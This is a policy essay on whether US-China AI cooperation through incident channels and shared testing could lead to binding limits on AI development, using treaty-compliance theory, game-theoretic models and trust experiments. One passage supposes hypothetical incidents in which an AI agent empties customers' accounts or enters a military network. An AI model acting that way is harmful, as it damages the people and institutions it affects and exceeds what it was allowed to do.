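Some officials worry that cooperation would give a rival knowledge as well as time. Hürriyet Daily News' *China urges AI cooperation as US seeks to retain lead* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Bessent accused Chinese developers of using American models to improve their own and called the practice theft. An official who believes this will ask what a Chinese institute could learn from any test or incident report. But Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange testing practices, so he presumably thinks some kinds of cooperation give away little.

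### China's position

China has also rejected calls to slow AI development, though it is more favourable to global governance. In September 2026 the heads of the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development of the most advanced models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also argued that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger American security. When reporters asked about these calls, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The ministry told NBC News more explicitly that no one can stop the progress of AI and that countries should cooperate on its risks instead of holding it back, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Китай слідом за Трампом не підтримує сповільнення розвитку ШІ*.

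Beijing has reason to distrust a slowdown proposed by people who also want to keep China behind. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* quotes an editorial in the state-backed *Global Times* that called Amodei's essay an attempt to curb Chinese AI through technological barriers. American export controls on chips reinforce that distrust.

Economic growth is another reason. At a forum in Hong Kong in December, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and that regulation should make systems trustworthy instead of holding the technology back (Faisal 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, citing the *South China Morning Post*). Gao does not speak for the government, but his view is consistent with the ministry's.

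Chinese officials combine this refusal with calls for coordination on safety. The day after his remarks on fear-mongering, Guo called for prompt safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control and repeated Beijing's support for a leading UN role, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that their countries should coordinate on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China therefore has not ruled out binding safety rules, but it has publicly rejected rules that would slow its own development.

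Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing favour modest steps for much the same reasons as Lonergan. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, wants practical cooperation alongside competition. A publication from her institute, the Center for International Security and Strategy, says that sweeping frameworks may be unrealistic and recommends building trust gradually through practical cooperation. The centre is closer to the optimists, though, because it expects these steps to change the relationship.

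### What would count against these views

The crisis-avoidance case rests on two claims, either of which could be wrong without the other. The claim that channels are useful would be weaker if a serious incident occurred and the responsible government stayed silent, or if it sent a warning that the other side ignored. Lonergan concedes that states can easily abandon voluntary measures and that negotiating them can become an end in itself. Years of meetings about procedure without any timely notices would suggest that the negotiations had become an end in themselves. Success is harder to observe because a crisis that never happens leaves little evidence. The best evidence would be a record showing that officials delayed a response because they received a message.

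The other claim, that no treaty will follow, would be wrong if Washington and Beijing accepted a binding limit, even one they negotiated from scratch after a disaster.

The case against binding limits depends on how much a country would lose by keeping to one. A way to detect cheating without exposing company secrets would remove much of Sacks's objection. Evidence for Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's view that racing endangers even the winner would weaken the argument for protecting a lead. The case against limits would be stronger if a rival used shared tests to improve its own models, or agreed to a limit and secretly trained beyond it.

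## The case that small steps leave the core questions unresolved

Governments could exchange test methods and incident reports for years and come no closer to deciding whether to limit AI development. Sceptics expect this, and some think the small steps would make a limit less likely. They make four independent arguments. The two oldest come from scholars of treaties and European integration who were not writing about AI, so applying them to AI takes some care.

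### Depth and enforcement

By the early 1990s, a group of lawyers and political scientists had concluded that states mostly keep their treaties, even though violators rarely face punishment. They thought a state that breaks a treaty usually needs clearer rules or practical help, and that penalties matter little.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, called this group the managerial school. They agreed with it that compliance was high but doubted that this proved much, using a story about school orchestras to explain why. A school board member counts the wrong notes at concerts in her own district, where the orchestras have lost three-quarters of their rehearsals, and in a neighbouring district that has made no cuts. The counts are about the same, so she decides rehearsals are useless. She has overlooked the possibility that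 her orchestras switched to easier music. Likewise, states seldom spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break, so most existing treaties are ones that states find fairly easy to keep.

On this reasoning, even if Washington and Beijing sent every promised incident notice for five years, they would have kept only a small promise.

A hypothetical example shows why a more demanding agreement needs stronger enforcement. Two states each gain nothing without an agreement. A state that cheats does better for one year, until the other suspends the agreement as punishment.

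| Agreement | Yearly gain if both comply | Gain in the year of cheating | Extra gain from cheating | Suspension needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 year |
| Deep | 6 | 20 | 14 | 3 years |

Under the shallow agreement, a state that cheats gains 1 and then loses 2 for each year of suspension, so a one-year suspension is enough to deter cheating. Under the deep agreement, it gains 14 and then loses 6 for each year. It would lose only 12 over two years, so the suspension has to last three. Both states would be better off with the deep agreement, but they can have it only if they are willing to punish cheating for longer.

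Downs and his co-authors found the same pattern in a model of two states that start with tariffs of 100 per cent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent holds if each state expects two periods of punishment for cheating. As the cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, and even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including how much states care about the future.

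That last assumption is a serious problem for AI. The threat to suspend an agreement works only on a state that still wants the agreement after it has cheated. If one secret training run could give a state a lasting lead, it might not care much if cooperation ended. A limit on AI development would then depend on catching the run early, or on a penalty that still hurts afterwards, such as cutting off the state's access to chips, as Belfield proposes.

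The paper's historical evidence is suggestive. Downs and colleagues point out that the SALT II agreement of 1979 would have let American and Soviet nuclear stockpiles grow by 50 to 70 per cent, roughly what both sides had planned anyway. In trade, enforcement grew as cooperation steadily deepened. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), members authorised sanctions only once. Its successor, the World Trade Organization, authorises retaliation automatically unless every member objects.

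The best reply comes from the managerial school itself. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) adopt the working assumption that states generally tend to keep their treaties, though they do not claim to have measured how often this happens and doubt that anyone could. They reason that governments lack the resources to keep reweighing the pros and cons of every promise, so officials follow the agreed rule by routine. Negotiation also changes what a government believes its interests are, because many agencies must argue over them before it can take a position. When a state falls short, the usual causes are vague wording, a lack of money or expertise, or the time that large changes take.

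Their remedy is persistent questioning, which removes a government's excuses until it must either comply or openly defy the rule. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, although the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of national territory. Soviet officials said it tracked objects in space. After years of argument they admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar, and the treaty stayed in force throughout the dispute. But Washington had also tied progress on future arms agreements to the radar, which is hard to distinguish from a penalty.

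Both sides also cite oil tankers as evidence. For more than twenty years, limits on how much oil a ship could discharge at sea had little effect. In 1978 governments began to require separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance was almost perfect. Chayes and Chayes emphasise that port officials could easily see whether a ship had the tanks, while Downs and colleagues emphasise that ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Both explanations are probably right, because a penalty is of little use unless someone can detect the offence.

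The two sides are closer than their dispute suggests on whether small steps can grow. Chayes and Chayes recommend starting with light obligations and raising them with experience, as states did to protect the ozone layer. They also say that a loose agreement may start more serious attention to a problem. Downs and his co-authors grant that cooperation may begin with agreements that need little enforcement, but they expect it to stall unless enforcement grows or the incentives change. They say that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute resolution and enforcement combined.

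Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race endangers the winner too. If incident data convinced both governments of this, they would be less tempted to cheat, and a limit would need less enforcement. The depth argument is strong against a series of steps that neither adds enforcement nor changes what each government wants.

### High politics

In 1965 Charles de Gaulle withdrew French ministers from meetings of the European Economic Community, and the spillover that Ernst Haas had described seemed to stop. Hoffmann (1966), in *Obstinate or Obsolete?*, argued that de Gaulle was not the only cause. In his account, states will pool control over trade or farming because a gain on one matter can make up for a loss on another. They do not accept such exchanges on vital matters, including defence and foreign policy, which he called high politics. A government can compensate its farmers for a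 bad trade deal, but it has no equivalent way to make up for losing the ability to defend itself.

Functionalists had hoped to take sovereignty apart like an artichoke, leaf by leaf. Hoffmann replied that an artichoke has a heart, and that governments watch it more closely as the leaves disappear. He also thought that vagueness about the final goal helped only at the start, and he compared relying on it to Russian roulette, which is "fine only as long as the gun is filled with blanks". People who wanted a European superstate and people who wanted to abolish power politics could both support lower tariffs, but they could not agree on a European foreign policy.

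He therefore disagrees with the optimists' view that each step in cooperation creates pressure for the next. He argues that the steps get harder as they approach the matters that states care about most.

Most exchanges of test methods benefit both countries. If Chinese researchers develop a better way to tell whether a model is deceiving its users, American researchers can use it without making China less secure. Tests for biological or cyber weapons are an exception because they contain dangerous information. Incident reports are harder to classify because some reveal much more than others. A notice about a shopping agent that emptied customers' accounts reveals little, while one about an agent that entered a military network may reveal both what the agent can do and how weak the network is. Evaluation access becomes a security risk somewhere between letting a foreign tester query a released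 model and letting that tester inspect the weights of an unreleased one.

A limit on AI development clearly falls under high politics, at least while both governments expect AI to affect their military strength and rank in the world. They could therefore share many tests without either becoming more willing to accept a limit.

An economic issue can also become a security issue. Hoffmann warned that disputes over vital interests could spoil cooperation on economic matters, and something similar has happened with advanced chips. American officials once treated them mostly as ordinary exports but now restrict them for security reasons. Testing could also become a security issue if Washington decided that Chinese developers were learning too much from it.

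Hoffmann adds that smaller states are better suited to common institutions, because they have less high politics to protect and do worse when they bargain alone. Countries with no leading AI developer might therefore readily accept binding rules on testing, but the two states whose consent matters most for a limit would be the last to accept one.

An obvious objection is that states do sign binding agreements on security. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles. Downs and his co-authors count the treaty among the deeper arms agreements, although they suspect that political change in the Soviet Union made the agreement easier. Hoffmann could accept this example, because he was explaining why European states would not merge into a larger political unit, and a limit on AI development would leave the United States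 and China fully sovereign. He also conceded that cooperation had constrained the nation-state, which he compared to Gulliver tied down by the Lilliputians.

His argument therefore suggests that Washington could not win Beijing's consent to a limit by freely sharing test methods or incident reports. It does not show that a limit is impossible, but each government would have to think the limit itself made its country safer.

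### Displacement

A small agreement might also use up the public pressure and staff time that a larger one needs. When reporters ask about the dangers of AI, a minister can point to the new incident channel, and worried voters may relax. Meanwhile, the few officials who understand the subject may spend their time handling incident reports instead of working on the larger agreement.

Leaders might use a small agreement to claim progress and avoid signing a stronger one, but this is hard to demonstrate because it requires knowing what the government would have done without the small agreement. The evidence is mostly indirect. Chayes and Chayes say that states sometimes sign human rights treaties to appease a constituency at home or abroad, with little intention of carrying them out. This supports the idea that leaders use agreements to claim progress, but it does not show that they would otherwise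 have signed something stronger.

A plan to clean up the Mediterranean raises the same difficulty. According to Downs and his co-authors, governments agreed on it only by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution increased. The plan clearly failed, but its failure doesn't show whether it took the place of a better one.

A small step may also provoke resistance. Duck of Minerva (2013), a blog on international politics, describes a model by the political scientist Stephen Chaudoin in which an international institution publicises the benefits of cooperation. This may rouse people who would gain from a change of policy, but it also warns those who benefit from the current policy, and they may then fight harder to keep it. A shared report of a dangerous AI failure could similarly mobilise the public in favour of a limit and companies against it. The two effects might cancel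 out, though this process differs from displacement.

A sceptic could also say that the incident channel gave Washington and Beijing an easy way to respond to pressure for slower AI development. They agreed on it in September 2026, the same month in which the heads of three leading American AI companies called for a slowdown. But both governments had publicly opposed slowing down, and if neither would have accepted a limit anyway, the channel did not take the place of one.

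Even insincere agreements can have consequences their signatories did not intend. Chayes and Chayes credit human rights agreements with helping to inspire the revolutions of the 1980s in Latin America and Eastern Europe, although some governments signed them without seriously intending to comply. Campaigners could quote their rulers' promises back to them. They could use an AI incident channel in the same way, for instance if an accident that was never reported through it later became public.

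Better evidence of displacement would be a legislator who dropped a bill because the channel existed, or a negotiator who withdrew a proposed limit and cited the incident talks as the reason. Polls showing that public concern fell after each announcement would also help. Without such evidence, displacement is a reason for leaders to present small agreements carefully, but a weak reason to refuse them.

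### The companies that hold the information

The fourth argument is that governments are the wrong parties to the exchange. Al-Sayed (2026) makes this argument in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. She compares the proposed AI channel with the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987. The centers exchange official notices at any hour.

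Those centres mostly carry notices about what governments are doing under arms control agreements. When Moscow gives notice that it plans to move or destroy a missile, it is reporting on something it controls. With AI, the first people to know about a problem usually work for a company. Al-Sayed describes American regulation as light, with companies encouraged but not required to let the government examine their models. She says some recent intrusions became known only because the companies reported them. She considers a channel like the nuclear one pointless without domestic regulation and ways to hold companies to account.

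Arms control treaties specify many of the events that the nuclear centres must report. Washington and Beijing, by contrast, have agreed on a channel for AI before agreeing on any limits, so no treaty specifies what they should report through it.

Al-Sayed also thinks that focusing on governments could do harm by making corporate accountability a lower priority and obscuring failures that developers are responsible for. If an American company's AI agent damages a Chinese port, diplomats may treat the accident as a matter between two states and pay less attention to the company's poor safeguards. But diplomacy could also increase accountability, because an American official who has to explain the damage to Beijing has a strong reason to demand answers from the company.

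International promises can also come before domestic rules and give governments a reason to write them. Chayes and Chayes discuss treaties in which states promise to cut sulphur dioxide, most of which comes from power stations, vehicles and other sources that diplomats do not control. To keep the promise, each state has to pass laws and build an agency that can enforce them. Al-Sayed allows for something similar with AI, saying that fixed formats for notices could make governments think about technical and organisational questions, which might lead to wider rules. For example, if the form has a field for whether the agent is still running, an official who can never fill it in may start to ask for a law that makes companies tell her.

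The sulphur treaties, however, created a legal duty to report, while a government in a voluntary channel can decline to answer. Even a legal duty may produce poor information. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, only about half its members had fully reported their use of the restricted chemicals, as it required. The others often lacked the expertise to do so. The United States and China have more capacity than most of those countries, but their officials would still depend on what companies noticed and chose to record.

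This objection is easier to answer than the other three, because either government could require its companies to report incidents without waiting for the other to do the same. But answering it would not settle the core questions, since a government that knew about and reported every incident in its country could still refuse to limit development. Al-Sayed's argument therefore weakens the claim that the channel will prevent crises more than it weakens the claim that the channel might lead to a treaty.

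### Agreeing on the objective first

Hoffmann complained that the builders of Europe had substituted "motion as an end in itself" for agreement on goals. Some advocates of an AI treaty want to avoid that mistake by settling the goal first. For example, governments would agree that nobody may build superintelligence until it is safe, and negotiators would then work out thresholds and inspections.

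Negotiations in other fields often start with a shared aim and unsettled details. Two countries that want more trade begin talks without knowing which industries each will insist on protecting. In nuclear arms control, a common interest in avoiding nuclear war helped sustain decades of talks that produced separate treaties on testing, the spread of weapons and the size of arsenals. A clear aim also helps negotiators respond when someone finds a loophole, because they can ask whether the activity defeats the purpose of the agreement. Advocates contrast this with the pandemic agreement that the World Health Organization's members adopted in 2025. Governments had called for a treaty before they agreed on what it should achieve, and their aims ranged from vaccine access to animal health.

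The most detailed proposal for a halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The paper defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It argues that nobody knows how to make such a system pursue human interests, and that developers are not on course to find out in time. It also argues that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable, since regulators of nuclear power and other industries guard against much less likely disasters that would kill far fewer people.

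The proposal takes a position on each of the core questions:

- On whether to limit development, it would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people continued to use existing AI.
- It sets the limit by the amount of computing used in training. It would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban would apply at a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act sets its main threshold for extra scrutiny. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the permitted maximum.
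- An international coalition would verify the limit by locating and monitoring AI chips, and the United States and China could also check each other independently.
- On costs, Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its lead, that industry and financial markets would suffer, and that inspections might leak secrets.

They would also restrict some research, because better training methods could make a permitted run more dangerous. They want nearly every country to join. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a halt by the United States and China alone would gain perhaps a couple of years. Countries that held out could face sanctions, and the coalition would disrupt their AI development if necessary. In Downs and his co-authors' terms, this is a very deep agreement with strong enforcement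 to match.

Scher and colleagues have already drafted a full treaty, while others would leave the details until later. They expect leaders to need a treaty quickly if they ever become alarmed enough to act. They do not object to small steps as such, and they describe a series of stages that would lead up to the halt. Unlike the gradualists, they want governments to know where the steps lead.

But a shared objective may not be enough. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union both proposed to rid the world of nuclear weapons. The American plan, which Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations, would have set up international control and inspection before the United States gave up its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the ban first. They never settled the difference, and both went on to build large arsenals. Technical details can decide which side takes the greater risk, so postponing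 them may postpone the hardest part of the negotiation.

Governments can also agree on an objective so broad that it rules nothing out. Xi has said that AI should remain under human control, and the American government could say the same without stopping any training runs. An objective can guide negotiations on a limit only if it specifies something that states may not build.

Neither government is close to accepting such an objective, since both reject a slowdown. Researchers also disagree about the danger. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome once AI outperformed people at every task. That is a large minority for such a grave risk, but diplomats could not treat it as a consensus.

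Advocates of a halt therefore have to explain what would make both governments want one. A disaster might, or a dangerous result that both American and Chinese testers had reproduced. In the second case, the objective-first approach would depend on the kind of technical cooperation that the optimists recommend.

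## Whether cooperation at low stakes shows how a state will act at high stakes

If the United States and China exchange honest incident notices for two years, each will know that the other tells the truth about accidents. But a government that planned to cheat on a limit on AI development would also have good reason to send honest notices first, so that its rival agreed to the limit. The notices may therefore reveal less than optimists hope about whether either country would keep to a limit. How much a first step reveals depends largely on its size compared with the next step.

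### A model with two rounds

Suppose two states deal with each other twice, for example first to exchange incident notices and then to limit training. A state's gains in each round are proportional to the stakes, which are s₁ in the first round and s₂ in the second. If both states defect, neither gains anything. For each unit of stake, an untrustworthy state gains c if both cooperate and a larger amount, g, if it defects while its partner cooperates. It counts a second-round gain at only a fraction d of its value, because the gain comes later and the relationship may end first. Its partner cooperates in the first round, and in the second only if the state cooperated in the first.

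Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so an untrustworthy state will certainly defect then. It only has to decide whether to defect sooner. If it defects at once, it gains g·s₁ and then nothing. If it waits, it gains c·s₁ in the first round and g·s₂ in the second, which it values at d·g·s₂. It therefore defects at once when

g·s₁ > c·s₁ + d·g·s₂

Moving c·s₁ to the left and dividing both sides by s₂ and by (g − c) gives

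s₁/s₂ > d·g/(g − c)

With g = 3, c = 0.5 and d = 0.6, the right-hand side is 1.8/2.5, or 0.72, so an untrustworthy state will defect in the first round only if the first stake is at least 72% of the second. If the first stake is 1 and the second is 20, defecting at once is worth 3, while waiting is worth 0.5 + 36 = 36.5. Every untrustworthy state will then cooperate in the first round, as a trustworthy one would, so the partner learns nothing from that round.

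A larger first step would reveal more about how a state will act at high stakes, but it would also expose the partner to most of the loss it was trying to avoid. Defection at low stakes, however, is very informative, because a state that cheats when it has little to gain and much to lose is either untrustworthy or unable to do what it promised.

The model makes the strong assumptions that each state knows the payoffs, sees what the other did, and keeps the same character throughout. It also assumes that the partner automatically rewards cooperation, which is odd if cooperation at low stakes is no evidence of how a state will act at high stakes.

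### Suspicious partners and longer sequences

The result changes if the partner is more careful. Suppose it thinks that 30 in every 100 such states are trustworthy, and it will cooperate in the second round only if the chance that a state is trustworthy is at least 50 per cent. If all 70 untrustworthy states pretended, that chance would still be 30 per cent, so the partner would refuse and pretending would be pointless. But if none of them pretended, the partner could trust any state that cooperated, and pretending would be worthwhile again.

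Game theorists resolve this with mixed strategies, in which each side chooses at random with fixed odds. Here 30 of the 70 untrustworthy states pretend and 40 defect at once, so the first round exposes more than half of them. Of the 60 states that cooperate, half are trustworthy, which is just enough for the partner to be willing to cooperate again. But the partner must do so rarely enough that pretending is no better than defecting at once. With stakes of 1 and 20, the partner can cooperate in the second round only about 7 per cent of the time. With a first stake of 10, it can do so 69 per cent of the time. A tiny first step can therefore expose some untrustworthy states, but it seldom leads to the larger agreement.

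Adding more rounds can also help. With the same numbers, an untrustworthy state gains by waiting only if the next stake is at least 39 per cent larger than the current one. If stakes rise by 35 per cent each round, the state does best to defect in the first round, when defection does the least damage. Ten such rises take the stake from 1 to about 20.

That result depends on a long wait between rounds. If the states fit all ten increases into the time that originally separated two rounds, d rises to about 0.95. The threshold becomes 1.14, and an untrustworthy state will wait even if the stakes do not rise. Patience usually makes cooperation easier, but here it also makes it easier for an untrustworthy state to keep pretending.

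### Starting small and costly reassurance

*Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models two partners who are each unsure whether the other is trustworthy. They set the stakes of their dealings together, and each decides over time whether to cooperate or betray. The paper shows that only one equilibrium, a set of strategies in which neither partner would gain by changing their own, survives a strict condition on renegotiation. The condition allows for partners who reconsider their plan as they learn about each other. In the equilibrium that survives, the partners start with low stakes.

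*Starting Small and Commitment* (2002) examines the most efficient equilibria. Partners still generally start small and raise the stakes, but unlike in the earlier model, their behavior quickly reveals who is trustworthy. Two trustworthy partners can also reach cooperation however pessimistic they are at first. This suggests that governments able to commit to a schedule for raising the stakes might learn about each other faster than governments free to revise it after every success.

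Watson's result is encouraging for the optimists, but the partners in his model can choose how fast the stakes grow, and Washington and Beijing may not be able to. They could start with a generous limit on training and lower it in stages, but if one secret training run could give a state a lasting lead, the stakes would be high even under a generous limit.

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd examined how a state can reassure a suspicious rival, focusing on costly signals, which are actions that an untrustworthy state would be reluctant to copy. He found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

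A costly signal therefore doesn't necessarily show that a state is trustworthy. In a hypothetical example, a trustworthy state values later cooperation at 12, and an untrustworthy one values the chance to exploit it at 20. If sending a signal means a sacrifice of 10 for either state, both will send it. The signal separates them only if the untrustworthy state would lose more than 20 by sending it and the trustworthy one less than 12. Giving up a weapon that is useful mainly for surprise attack might meet this condition, because a state with no plans to attack would lose little.

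Companies can create some of the cost. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* considers businesses under strong competitive pressure that make expensive changes because they expect two countries to cooperate. If the changes are expensive enough, a well-meaning leader can reveal his intentions just by announcing them, because a leader who meant to back out would have to consider the losses to firms at home that had believed him. AI companies would provide this kind of reassurance only if they changed their plans because of an announcement, for example by redesigning their chips for a monitored market. A new channel for sharing incidents gives them little reason to do so.

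### Osgood's graduated steps

The psychologist Charles Osgood thought small steps could change how a rival behaved as well as reveal its intentions. In 1962 he set out a strategy called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One state makes a series of small conciliatory moves without waiting for a deal, and invites its rival to respond in kind. If the rival does, the next moves can be larger.

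Osgood (1983) gives ten rules in *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind*. The state must keep enough nuclear and conventional force to answer an attack. It announces each move in advance as part of a policy of reducing tension, carries it out on schedule whatever the rival has promised, and makes it as easy to verify as possible. It varies the subject and place of its moves to avoid weakening itself or pressing the rival too hard in any one area. It continues for a considerable time even if the rival does nothing. It asks for a response but does not dictate one, because Osgood believed a rival's voluntary act did most to soften its attitude.

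He asked for such persistence because people who see their own side as good and the other as bad can easily dismiss a single friendly gesture as a trick. They will approve of an action by their own government and condemn the same action by a rival. He expected a long series of announced and completed moves to be harder to explain away.

Unlike the two-round model, GRIT does not require the state that starts it to know whether its rival is trustworthy, because the early concessions are small enough that the state can bear the loss if the rival does not reciprocate. Trustworthiness matters more as the concessions grow, and a rival that plans to exploit a large one can reciprocate the small ones first. Osgood's limit on risk protects the first state's ability to retaliate with force, but it offers less protection against a rival that uses the time to build a better AI model.

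Osgood also warned that threats and conciliatory moves destroy each other's credibility. If he was right, Washington weakened any reassurance from the Shenzhen meeting by tightening chip controls the same week. He considered a 1963 exchange between Kennedy and Khrushchev the only real trial of a consistent strategy, so most of the evidence on gradual steps comes from laboratory experiments.

### What happens in the laboratory

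*Building rational cooperation* (Andreoni and Samuelson, 2006) reports the experiment closest to the two-round model. In it, 110 undergraduates at the University of Wisconsin each played 20 games, with a new partner every time, for 1,100 games in all. Each game had two rounds, and in each round a student could either take some points or give the partner three times as many. Each round was a prisoner's dilemma, because a student always earned more by taking, but both students did better if both gave than if both took. The points a student could take totaled 10 over the two rounds, and the experimenters varied how many were available in each round.

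| Points at stake, round one and round two | Cooperation in round one | Cooperation in round two | Average joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 17% | 38% | 27.5 |
| 7 and 3 | 16% | 22% | 27.1 |
| 5 and 5 | 42% | 14% | 31.2 |
| 4 and 6 | 55% | 16% | 32.7 |
| 3 and 7 | 67% | 13% | 31.6 |
| 1 and 9 | 78% | 8% | 26.0 |

As the experimenters shifted more of the stakes to the second round, more students cooperated in the first round and fewer in the second. With stakes of 1 in the first round and 9 in the second, more than three-quarters cooperated in the first round and only one in twelve in the second. Among the games with stakes in both rounds, there were 232 in which both students cooperated in the first round. In the second round of those games, both cooperated in only 26 and both defected in 127.

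Starting small still did some good. Joint payoffs were highest when the second round was worth one and a half to two times as much as the first, but even then they averaged only 32.7 points, well short of the 60 that two students could earn by always cooperating. *Starting Small* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2016) concludes that if too much of the stake is in the second round, conduct in the first becomes cheap talk and conveys no information.

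The two-round formula predicts that students would pretend to be cooperative more often than they did. In this game, a student who cared only about money and could count on a trusting partner would cooperate at first unless the first stake was more than three times the second. Yet most students defected at once even when the stakes were equal. The students probably expected, correctly, that partners would not trust them in the second round.

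Gradual steps worked much better in an experiment with no reward for cheating. *One Step at a Time* (Ye, Zheng, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) reports on 256 people in 64 groups of four. In each of 12 periods, every member could contribute a set amount or keep it. Everyone made a profit if all four contributed, but if anyone held back, the others lost what they had put in. A person who expected the rest to contribute therefore did best to contribute too.

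Some groups played for a high stake of 14 points from the start. Others played for 2 points for the first six periods and then for 14. In a third set, the stake rose a little each period and reached 14 in the seventh. By the last period, 16.7 per cent of the groups that started at 14 were succeeding, compared with 33.3 per cent of those whose stake jumped and 61.1 per cent of those whose stake rose gradually. Fewer than half of the groups that had been succeeding at the low stake continued to succeed after the jump, while over 90 per cent of successful groups did so through the gradual rise.

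Ye and colleagues think gradual success made people more confident in one another. When the researchers reshuffled everyone into new groups, people from the gradual groups were 12.2 percentage points more likely to contribute at first. The effect faded when their new partners did not respond in the same way. In another experiment, people's estimates of how likely the others were to contribute rose and fell with the group's results.

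In *Incremental approaches to establishing trust*, Kurzban, Rigdon and Wilson (2008) studied investments in which one person sends money to another and depends on getting some back. In one version, the investor could make small but growing investments. In others, the investor could invest only once, could only send less each time, or could choose freely. The results were mixed. Repeated investment produced more cooperation than a single investment, and people who could choose seemed to prefer building trust gradually. That preference explains why small steps are appealing, but it is weaker evidence that they work.

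The first two experiments differ in the same way as the two views of an AI race in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's table. A government that thinks racing serves its interest is in the position of the Wisconsin students, while one that thinks a race endangers even the winner is closer to the groups of four, whose main worry was whether everyone else would join in.

### From students to states

Andreoni and Samuelson paid the students only $7 to $24 for games that took less than an hour. The students knew the payoffs exactly and saw at once what their partners had done. A government could lose far more than a few dollars, and it may never find out about a secret training run. Governments also have decades of dealings with each other, so two years of accurate incident notices should change an American official's opinion of Beijing less than they would change his opinion of a stranger.

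A state is also less consistent than a person. The ministry that sends honest notices may have no say over a secret military project, and the government that builds a good record may lose power before a limit takes effect.

Some differences between states and the students suggest that states would cooperate less. The students were more cooperative when less was at stake, and they became less cooperative with practice. When both rounds counted, they cooperated in 20 per cent of their second-round choices over all 20 games, but in 11 per cent over the last ten. States have much more at stake and have had plenty of practice. But they can also make cooperation safer in ways the students could not, such as through treaties, inspections and penalties that last for years.

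The percentages are therefore weak evidence of what Washington or Beijing would do. The incentive to pretend applies more readily to states, because it comes from the payoffs and does not depend on how students think. Direct evidence would be better, but Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested Kydd's model in a laboratory, note that little empirical work exists on how states reassure each other.

### Which AI steps reveal intentions

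A government might want its rival to accept a limit on training while secretly training beyond that limit itself. A cooperative step is evidence about whether the government has such a plan only if taking the step would make the plan harder to carry out.

| Step | What the insincere government gives up | What its rival learns about its intentions |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging test methods | Almost nothing | Very little |
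| Reporting an accident that the rival has already noticed | Some pride, and perhaps a company's secrets | Little |
| Reporting an accident in a secret model | The secrecy of the project | Something, if the rival can confirm the report |
| Opening the records of all its large data centres | Places to hide a training run | A lot, if the list is complete |
| Pausing its largest training runs | Part of the lead it hopes to gain | A lot, if the pause is long and the rival can check it |

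The September 2026 arrangement and the talks around it make roughly the first two steps possible. An insincere government could take both without losing anything it needed for its plan.

Reporting an accident involving a secret model is a more promising sign of sincerity, because a sincere government loses only some commercial or military information, while an insincere one may expose the whole project. But an insincere government can keep quiet, and its rival will usually not know there was an accident to report. The rival can learn something from that silence only if it finds out about the accident some other way.

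Opening every large data centre comes closest to meeting Kydd's condition. It would harm a government with an undeclared training run far more than one without, although both would worry about spies. A tour of one data centre chosen by the host would reveal much less, since the host could move the run elsewhere.

An insincere government would lose time in the race during a trial pause, but the trial might have to be very long. With the numbers in the two-round model, if the stake grows in proportion to the length of the pause, a trial for a five-year limit would have to last more than three and a half years before every untrustworthy state preferred to cheat immediately. A shorter trial could still expose some of them, as the mixed strategies show. Even a brief pause would limit AI development, so it is not one of the small steps that governments are now discussing.

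Some low-stakes steps are useful because they reveal a state's competence, whatever they show about its intentions. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson 1999) describes buyers who give a trial order to a supplier in a developing country to find out whether it can handle a large one. The trial is informative even if the supplier hides its plans, because it cannot deliver good products that it is unable to make. Similarly, if an American agency gets an accurate notice to Beijing within an hour, it has shown that it can get information out of an AI company quickly. That ability would matter under any limit that relied on notices.

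Test methods and incident data also give governments information they can use without trusting each other's motives. If the results convinced both governments that racing was dangerous even for the winner, their situation would be more like that of the groups of four than that of the Wisconsin students, and gradual steps would be more likely to work.

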